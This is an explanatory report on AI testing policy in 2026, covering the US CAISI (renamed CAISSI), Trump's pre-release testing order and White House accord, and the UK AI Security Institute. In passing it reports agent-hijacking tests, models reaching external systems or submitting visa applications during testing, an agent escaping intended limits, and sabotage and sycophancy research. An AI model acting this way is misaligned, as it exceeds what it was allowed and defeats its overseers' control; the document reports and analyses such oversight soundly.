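By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, the Miami Herald reported. The public saw only some of them, and the best-known were of Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI compared several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on capability, cost and security. One test measured agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, to divert it from its user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American models. CAISI published an evaluation of a later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026.

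These reports fulfilled the task Lutnick had added and benefited American companies competing with DeepSeek. But they also used the kind of testing the institute had been set up to do, and the results gave developers useful information about a model they could download and build on.

Other work continued with little change of purpose. NIST's news list includes guidance on the statistics of evaluating language models, a study of how organisations monitor AI systems after release, and an agreement to evaluate AI that federal agencies are considering buying. CAISI also worked with the British institute.

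The clearest case of growth under the new administration is the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which Raimondo's department set up on 20 November 2024 to carry out Biden's national security memorandum. It brought the institute together with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Members were to build tests together and try to provoke dangerous behaviour from models in areas such as nuclear and biological security, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. In May 2026, staff added a note to NIST's original announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, saying that the taskforce had kept expanding under CAISI and included more than ten agencies.

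On 5 May 2026 CAISI also announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and targeted research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A spokesperson told Axios that the 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were still running, under memoranda that CAISI had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. Axios called the expansion a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for innovation without guardrails.

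The two voluntary agreements, though among the weakest commitments legally, outlasted the executive order that was in force when the companies signed them. The companies had reasons to stay in them. Government testers have access to classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that private laboratories lack, and a company that has already given one federal office access to its model can argue against further demands. In early June 2026, OpenAI publicly called for CAISI to be strengthened.

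### Directors and publications in 2026

Control of CAISI was moving towards the White House by then. In about April 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage it jointly: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The invitation became public only in October, when the news site The Information reported it, citing a senior Commerce official (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Also that April, a new CAISI director left within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after roughly three months, and the departure was confirmed on 20 July (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). NIST's director has since served as CAISI's acting head.

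On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal's Amrith Ramkumar reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story and names Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. The pause was to last while agencies implemented Trump's 2 June order on voluntary pre-release testing, but CAISI would keep evaluating models for the government's own use.

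The officials worried that people could use the newest models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic had recently shown that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding security flaws, and had at first given it only to selected organisations. A detailed report on what such a model can do and which safeguards fail could help an attacker. That risk is a serious reason to withhold technical details or delay a report until the developer has fixed a flaw. It does not justify withholding every finding about American models, since a summary can omit the details an attacker needs.

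The first prominent objection in Congress came from Senator Ted Budd, a member of the president's own Republican Party. In the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, he asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's public work on DeepSeek had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. Budd also pointed out that Trump's June order had put the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of a new, classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, with the NSA's director deciding when to share the results with developers and researchers. Lutnick's statement had limited CAISI to leading unclassified evaluations, so it had no obvious claim to this work.

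The pause was only partial. On 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's story, CAISI published an evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with downloadable weights when it was released in June. It was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 in overall ability, a lag of about six months, and close to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026 in cyber ability, a lag of about four months.

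CAISI placed the models on a scale where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance of solving a task would succeed about 91 per cent of the time if it were 400 points stronger. In the safety tests, GLM-5.2 would help an agent develop cyberattacks and refused fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but it appeared harder to hijack than other Chinese models that CAISI had tested. The inclusion of that favourable finding suggests that the evaluation was not purely political.

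In August members of Congress began asking why the reports on AI systems had stopped. The center published an evaluation in July and new guidance in October, so the Associated Press was too broad when it wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that the government no longer told the public what it found when it tested new American models.

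### The order on "super intelligence" and the name CAISSI

The second change of name began with a speech to the United Nations in September 2026, in which Trump argued that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then polled his Truth Social followers on whether to call it "super intelligence" or "superior intelligence", and 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to the first. On 29 September he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI.

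Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order requires agencies to use the new term in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. SI means whatever American law already defines as AI. The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a definition for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the one in the statute.

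Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people in nearly every field. The order applies the term to any AI system, including spam filters. Some experts consider the new usage more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*).

Agencies complied quickly. NIST staff edited the agency's general page on AI, now NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), on the afternoon after the signing. The NSA's AI Security Center became its Super Intelligence Security Center. The name CAISSI was in use by 12 October, when Reuters reported on the body, so it probably dates from the two weeks after the order. A direct substitution would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", so someone in the administration must have chosen to reorder the words. The new order put innovation ahead of standards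 and kept an acronym that sounds almost the same.

This renaming brought no new mission comparable to Lutnick's in 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as his statement, in the same order and nearly the same words, with "SI" replacing "AI". The only other notable difference is that it refers to NIST staff where his statement referred to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. In late November the page's news section still listed the July evaluation of GLM-5.2 under the name CAISI.

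The institute's work later returned to autonomy, a risk that Lutnick had left off his list in 2025. In October, CAISSI, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency issued joint guidance on incidents involving super intelligence (NSA, 2026). *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes the guidance's ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents. By the time the guidance was issued, the risk had become demonstrable after a summer of alarming reports about AI systems evading their makers' control.

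On 24 November CAISSI invited comments on draft guidance about uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model, for example to plan an attack. The comment period for NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) runs until 22 February 2027.

### Who the testers report to

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told the site that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. Reuters carried the report the same day but could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment.

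Garance Burke's Associated Press story of 8 November, published by ABC News, cites two former government officials for the center's informal reporting line to the White House. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could raise the center's profile and perhaps bring it more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

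Burke compares the center with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. CAISSI can test an AI model if the developer agrees, but it has no power to set binding standards. It has released no public reports on new American models since June.

### Only a label, or a loss of trust?

A good deal of evidence supports the view that only the institute's name changed. It has stayed inside NIST with about the same budget. The companies that signed in 2024 have stayed, three more have joined, and the taskforce has grown. The institute's list of tasks has barely changed since June 2025. It also lost no legal independence, because it never had any. Under Biden, its first director came from the White House, and the commerce secretary could have replaced that director or blocked a report at any time.

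The opposing view is that the body lost what made its findings trustworthy. Outsiders can believe a test result if the testers are competent, have real access to the model and gain nothing from a particular answer, and if others can examine the work. CAISSI probably meets the first two conditions better than the institute did in 2024, because it has more practice and access to more companies' models. It meets the last two less well, because its officials report, at least informally, to people responsible for American leadership in AI, and since June it has kept its findings on new American models from the public.

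Selective publication is particularly damaging. If CAISSI publishes evaluations of Chinese models but not American ones, readers cannot tell whether an American model passed, failed or was never tested. The published results also become harder to interpret, even if accurate, because outsiders cannot check whether CAISSI would have released a similar finding about an American company. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues more broadly that agency cuts, contradictory impulses on regulation and openness to outside interests have undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks.

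The second view is stronger for the period since June 2026, and the first for most of the time before that. The turning point was the instruction to stop publishing, rather than either renaming. Lutnick's 2025 statement gave the institute a new name and a narrower mission but left the testing largely intact, and the order of September 2026 changed the vocabulary. The instruction limited what the public could learn. Officials gave it without a new name, a public document or a change of government, so anyone who followed only the official announcements would have missed it.

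This matters for any promise that relies on a government office to judge whether it has been kept. If a body like CAISI checked whether an AI system had kept its side of a deal like those Redwood Research proposes, the AI would have to trust whoever ran that body years later. The AI would also need some way to learn the body's conclusions, and an unpublished instruction could cut off that access.

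### How often American agencies are terminated

The institute survived a hostile change of administration, which seems to fit the belief that government bodies are hard to abolish. The best-known support for that belief is Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which found that of 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923, 148, or about 85 per cent, still existed in 1973.

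The political scientist David Lewis challenged this in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (*Journal of Politics*, 2002). Kaufman's comparison of two dates left out organisations that died young before 1923 and any that were both created and terminated between the dates. Lewis instead followed the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 from their beginnings, and found that 62 per cent had been terminated by the end of the period. That figure understates how many would eventually disappear, because the agencies created in the 1990s had had little time to fail.

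Lewis also modelled how the risk of termination varied over an agency's life, and found that political turnover raised that risk. An agency is in most danger when opponents of the politicians who created it come to power. The US institute was in this position in January 2025, when it was fourteen months old and the president who had created it had left office.

The institute's lack of a statute should have made it easier to close, since its opponents did not need a majority in Congress. Related research supports this indirectly. In *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), William Howell and Lewis studied 425 agencies created between 1946 and 1995 and found that those set up by executive action had significantly less insulation from presidential control than those set up by law. Insulation here means features such as a fixed term for the agency's head or a location outside the cabinet departments,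 neither of which the institute had. In later work, Lewis found that insulated agencies tend to last longer.

CAISI's survival is somewhat surprising. The new administration most likely kept it because it found it useful. CAISI could test Chinese models, give companies a single contact in the government and bring technical staff to national security work. Large companies also wanted to keep it. None of this protected the parts of the 2023 mission that the administration disliked.

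The comparison also depends on what counts as termination. The AI Safety Institute lasted 19 months if a new name and a revised mission count as the end of an agency, but it still existed in December 2026 if the test is continuity of staff, budget and location. Lewis's figures are a reasonable guide to whether an office will exist in ten years, but not to whether it will still do what its founders promised. A body without a statute is probably at greater risk of losing its original mission than of being abolished, because an administration that can rewrite the mission in a press release has little reason to abolish the body.

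## The return of pre-release testing in the United States in 2026

In June 2026, Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. He had revoked Biden's AI order less than seventeen months earlier, with no election in between. CAISI had been testing models by agreement all along, but the practice now had the president's backing, and he put security agencies in charge of it. The new policy was formally voluntary, but by the end of the summer, critics on the left and the right were calling it a licensing system.

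### What changed the administration's mind

Lawyers at Paul, Weiss described federal AI regulation as "totally hands-off" for more than a year before June. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the June order to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026.

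A model that is good at finding flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. If everyone gets it on the same day, an attacker needs to find only one flaw that a hospital or bank has not yet repaired. If the hospital gets the model a few weeks early, it can find and repair many of its flaws before attackers get the model. Someone then has to decide who counts as a defender. In *Government control of AI has begun*, Hashim thought this might be the first time the government had to decide who could use dangerous AI capabilities, and complained that the White House was improvising.

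Trump's order does not mention Mythos, but almost every task in it concerns cybersecurity, which fits this explanation. The focus on cybersecurity also let the administration adopt early testing without conceding that Biden had been right. In the order's opening section, Trump still takes credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers. The Brennan Center saw the order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with security risks it could no longer ignore.

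### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order applies to "covered frontier models" but does not define the term. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which are in charge of the classified tests, had 60 days to decide how capable a model must be to count as covered. The NSA's director makes the final decision after consulting CISA and White House officials.

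Under the order's text in the Federal Register, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer and the government together choose the "trusted partners" who get the model after the government has had it for up to 30 days. These partners might include companies that run critical infrastructure. The public may wait longer, because the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before its public release.

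Three days later Trump issued a memorandum on national security uses of AI. In it he told the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, so the government was asking for early access to products it also wanted to use.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several weaknesses in the scheme. Major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and 30 days might not be long enough to find the risks. Federal systems would also hold sensitive details about many companies' models, which would give hackers good reason to target them. The order also doesn't make clear which organisations should do the technical work. It gives NIST, CAISI's parent body, only a consulting role.

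Trump also stated that nothing in this section of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer limits what officials can do under that section, but not the powers they have under other laws.

On 3 August an official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The administration had still not published the framework in October, when *The Many Open Questions*, Conner's (2026) article for the legal site Lawfare, reported that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to the text, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to the British institute, which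 has tested American models before release.

In September, 28 organisations had signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that parts of the text might have to stay secret, but argued that showing the rules only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress could not write good legislation without knowing what the administration was already doing.

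### Compared with the reporting duty of 2023

The Congressional Research Service says some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, but it sees a shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. The two schemes differ in almost every way that matters to developers.

| | Biden's reporting duty (2023) | Trump's framework (2026) |
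|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Trigger | Computing power used in training, normally above 10²⁶ operations | Cyber ability, measured by classified tests |
| Risks covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying and evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| What the government gets | Written reports, including the developer's test results | Access to the model itself |
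| Timing | From the planning of a training run onwards | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Lead agencies | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Secrecy | Public rules, confidential reports | Classified tests, unpublished framework |

The 2026 scheme is better suited than Biden's order to checking a developer's claims, because officials who have the model can run their own tests instead of relying on the company's account of its results. Measuring ability directly can also identify dangerous models trained with too little computing power to meet the order's threshold.

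But officials can test a model's abilities only once it exists, so they may learn about it late. Biden's 2023 order would have required developers to report a large training run while they were still planning it. The 2026 framework's narrower range of risks is a bigger loss for anyone worried about misaligned AI. The framework would not cover a model that deceived its developers but had only modest hacking skills, while the 2023 order covered such a model if training it took enough computing power.

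Government oversight before release returned after its earlier legal basis was gone, on terms that neither side of the 2023 debate had asked for. Supporters of Biden's order had wanted a permanent requirement with public rules. Companies that welcomed the order's revocation had been spared some paperwork but now faced requests that could affect their launch dates. A government's commitments can change under the same president as well as after an election.

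### The dispute over de facto licensing

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and its publicly available version, Fable, until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. The company said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

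Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, wrote that people had been wondering whether the government was singling out Anthropic or applying a new policy to the whole industry, and concluded from OpenAI's delay that the policy was industry-wide. Hostility might have explained Anthropic's treatment, since the company was in a long-running legal fight with the Defense Department, but it could not easily explain why OpenAI also had to wait.

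Conner argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Officials set the standard, decide who gets early access and influence when the public can use a model. After what happened to Anthropic, other companies had reason to treat a request as an order. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached a similar conclusion in June and added that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval. Even the administration did not seem to know which safety standards would satisfy it.

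The administration says the scheme is voluntary. In its fact sheet, the White House contrasts it with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach", repeats the order's disclaimer and denies that officials are picking winners and losers. A legal argument also supports this position. Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing without using an existing statute or getting a new one, and that courts would quickly block any attempt.

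That argument is right about a formal licensing rule, but companies still have little protection against informal pressure. A company that agrees to a request has no mandate to challenge in court, and one that refuses risks action under a different power, such as export controls, which the order's disclaimer does not cover. OpenAI was free to refuse, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best products.

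"De facto licensing" fairly describes June and July 2026, when two leading companies could not sell their newest models freely without the government's agreement. It is harder to say whether the term still applied after August. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether developers routinely wait for approval or only inform the government of their plans.

A formal licensing system would be easier on developers in some ways, since it would normally include published criteria and an appeals process. Conner warns that without these, a president could give one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back a company's release while a favoured competitor went ahead. These abuses are hypothetical, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Conner proposes a law that would let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model,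 subject to public disclosure and court review.

Opponents of Biden's order had called it a barrier to innovation, and Trump's policy soon met the same objection. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk intelligence company RANE, warned that the restrictions could slow American developers and help Chinese ones. OpenAI cooperated but said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

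### The White House accord of 29 September

By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models reached external systems during testing, so the administration's problem was no longer limited to people potentially misusing models. Trump responded with a voluntary agreement covering how companies supervise their own models.

Trump signed the document with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives its title as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, did not sign.

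The text takes up about a page and describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, looking for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
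4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The accord addresses misaligned AI more directly than the June order because it calls for companies to monitor what a model does on its own as well as what people might do with it. It also covers training, when a developer can correct a problem before anyone outside the company uses the model. But it does not give the government access to the model.

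Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague 'Morally Binding' AI Deal* (2026) reports that he also said that day, "It's almost like a constitution in a way". The comparison is poor, since any of the six companies could withdraw. The reported terms also contain no promise by the government, so Trump's signature gives the companies nothing to rely on.

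The only overseers the accord provides for are the companies' own board committees. The most likely legal way to enforce the accord is probably through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue companies for deceiving consumers, including by breaking public promises. The FTC would have to show that a company had misled people, which is difficult when the promise is as general as having adequate controls. When Trump listed agencies that could deal with harmful uses of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

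Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used the same phrase. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as closer to finished and credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility. The accord's text allows both readings, since it suggests that making the measures law may eventually make sense. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center rejected self-policing altogether, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

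### Trump's statements and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump's public remarks in these months were a poor guide to policy, because their tone shifted while the pressure on developers kept growing. Two weeks before the signing, he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity as a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In early November he said he did not mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

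On 4 October, five days after the accord, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the force's leaders would be Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the FTC, which was not on Trump's September list. Clayton became the chair. The executive branch created the force, as it did the US institute.

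The force took its first "action" within days. The action followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications (Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The force adopted a charter in mid-October and told AI companies to report such incidents, warning that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The government was again telling developers to report to it, twenty-one months after Trump ended Biden's reporting duty. Biden's duty was meant to inform the government about models before they caused harm, whereas the new reports would come after an incident.

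In early December the force and the six signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed on dates for the accord's promises. Each company agreed to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then.

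The deadlines make compliance with the accord easier to check, because each company has until the end of the year to hire an auditor. The pledges remain voluntary, so the deadlines do not make the accord easier to enforce. There is also no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

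## The UK AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the UK AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute kept its name, chair and purpose when Labour took power in July 2024. On 14 February 2025, Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. It lost part of its original remit but continued to research misaligned AI and to publish. Its main weakness, which predates the renaming, is that it has no legal right to access the models it tests. Before the election, Labour promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by early December 2026.

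### From taskforce to institute

The institute began in the spring of 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million of public money. Ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November, at the time of the Bletchley summit. At a UK parliamentary hearing, a committee chair remarked on the "continual name changes". The witness for Sunak's government admitted that preparing for the summit had led ministers to talk mostly about safety, and wished they would give innovation equal emphasis.

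Ministers gave the institute a broad remit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* warned that AI could upend labour markets, concentrate unaccountable power in a few hands, and help people undermine public trust and international security. The planned tests covered four areas: dangerous uses such as weapons and hacking, effects on society, the strength of models' safeguards, and loss of human control. Sunak's launch announcement described risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

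Labour left this in place when it took office. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, had chaired the body since it was a taskforce and still did when Kyle spoke in Munich. The US institute's first director, by contrast, left within weeks of Trump's return.

### Kyle's reasons for the new name

Kyle could rename the institute in a speech because no statute had fixed its name or duties. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the change matched what most people would expect such a body to do. He said its staff were scientists and did not decide what counted as bias or discrimination.

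Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave a fuller explanation in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, he said, because his department dealt with those elsewhere. The department had a Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination, and a programme on AI assurance (checking that AI systems are safe and work as claimed).

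In the letter, Kyle also cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. A narrow reading of "security" would leave out the first of these risks. In Munich he had said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and that governments must avoid it at all costs.

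None of these reasons explains why Kyle acted in February 2025. The change of party is a weak explanation because Labour had already run the institute for seven months without objecting to its name. American politics explains the timing better. Kyle spoke 25 days after Trump revoked Biden's AI order and three days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit declaration. Trump had just complained of "ideological bias" in AI, and bias and free speech were the two subjects Kyle ruled out for the institute. Kyle also said British testing was "not a barrier to market access". He never gave the US government's views as a reason, so this motive is plausible but unproven.

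### Did the work change?

In the UK government press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". The same release announced a "revitalised" institute and a "reset". In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle went further and claimed that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

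| Subject | Plans of November 2023 | After February 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Test models for these risks | Main focus | Kept |
| Loss of human control | Test models for it | Still on the agenda | Kept |
| Effects on society | Study them | Research on how AI influences people | Partly kept |
| Bias | Named among the risks | Left to other government programmes | Dropped |
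| Freedom of speech | No stated task | Ruled out | No practical change |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | No separate team | New team working with the Home Office | Added |

Bias is the clear exception to Kyle's claim, because Sunak had named it when he launched the institute. The loss may have been small in practice, since Kyle did not identify any project that staff had to stop, and Hogarth agreed with him that the focus had been on security from the start. But neither of the programmes Kyle offered as substitutes gives government scientists access to an unreleased model to check how it treats different groups of people.

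The institute's work under its new name has not been confined to threats from hackers and terrorists, and it still includes research on misaligned AI. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million from governments, companies and charities for research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. In April 2026 it published an update on its tests of whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research, as a misaligned model might. The same month it published a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, which few people would call a security problem.

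The institute continued to report on the newest American models. It found that Anthropic's Mythos had substantially more offensive cyber capability than any model it had tested before (techUK, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. In May 2026 the institute reported that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That is about fivefold growth a year, and the latest models were ahead of the trend.

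Kyle said in Munich that Britain would test models from every country but could not discuss the results publicly. The AI Security Institute has since published some results on its website. It reports that two Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. The newer figure roughly matches CAISI's July estimate for GLM-5.2.

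According to an Associated Press comparison, the institute's budget in late 2026 was about eight times that of its American counterpart. The government says the Budget of November 2026 provided another £500 million for AI and cyber security. That sum has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as model testing, so the institute's share is unclear. Narayan, the minister for AI, said in the October speech that the institute employs more than a hundred technical experts.

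### The critics' case and the institute's record

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI and data affect society, objected in February 2025 that ministers had removed bias from the AI Security Institute's scope and risked leaving a range of harms to people unaddressed. The government can fairly reply that a hundred specialists cannot study everything and that few other bodies can test whether a model would help with biological weapons. That reply is weaker because no other office has taken over the tests that the AI Security Institute gave up.

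Another worry is that the government is too close to the companies. On the day of the renaming, ministers announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and for economic growth. The government was therefore seeking help from a company whose models its scientists were supposed to judge. Onwurah returned to this problem in September 2026, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking why Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, could take a lobbying role at Anthropic and still chair a public research agency. Neither case is evidence that anyone softened a test result, and the published findings on Mythos were unflattering.

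OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models for testing but object that British and American testers use different methods, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Without a common standard, a developer cannot easily tell whether two governments disagree about its model or have measured different things. The institute's findings are also nonbinding, so a company that disagrees with them can still release the model.

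The institute still has a strong record for a three-year-old body. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and attracting technical staff for less pay than companies offer. Several other national institutes use Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, and ten countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

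The institute's worst failure came in the summer of 2026, when an AI agent it was testing took actions its operators had not intended. Staff had deliberately enabled internet access in the test environment. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the institute had stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results, and was tightening its controls. The institute reported the failure openly, but its containment should have been better, given that it advises others on containing AI agents.

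### No legal right to see a model

Without a statute, the institute cannot order a company to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. Developers cooperate because the testing is useful to them and because refusing would look bad. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could replace this reliance on goodwill.

The arrangement failed twice in September 2026. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked the prime minister about it in the Commons (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*,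 counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, explains that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) gives a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". The first reason has some force, because a model that is good at finding software flaws could expose American networks if it leaked during testing abroad, though an ally's government laboratory would not be the first place to worry about leaks.

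On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption had lasted 17 days. On 12 October British ministers confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

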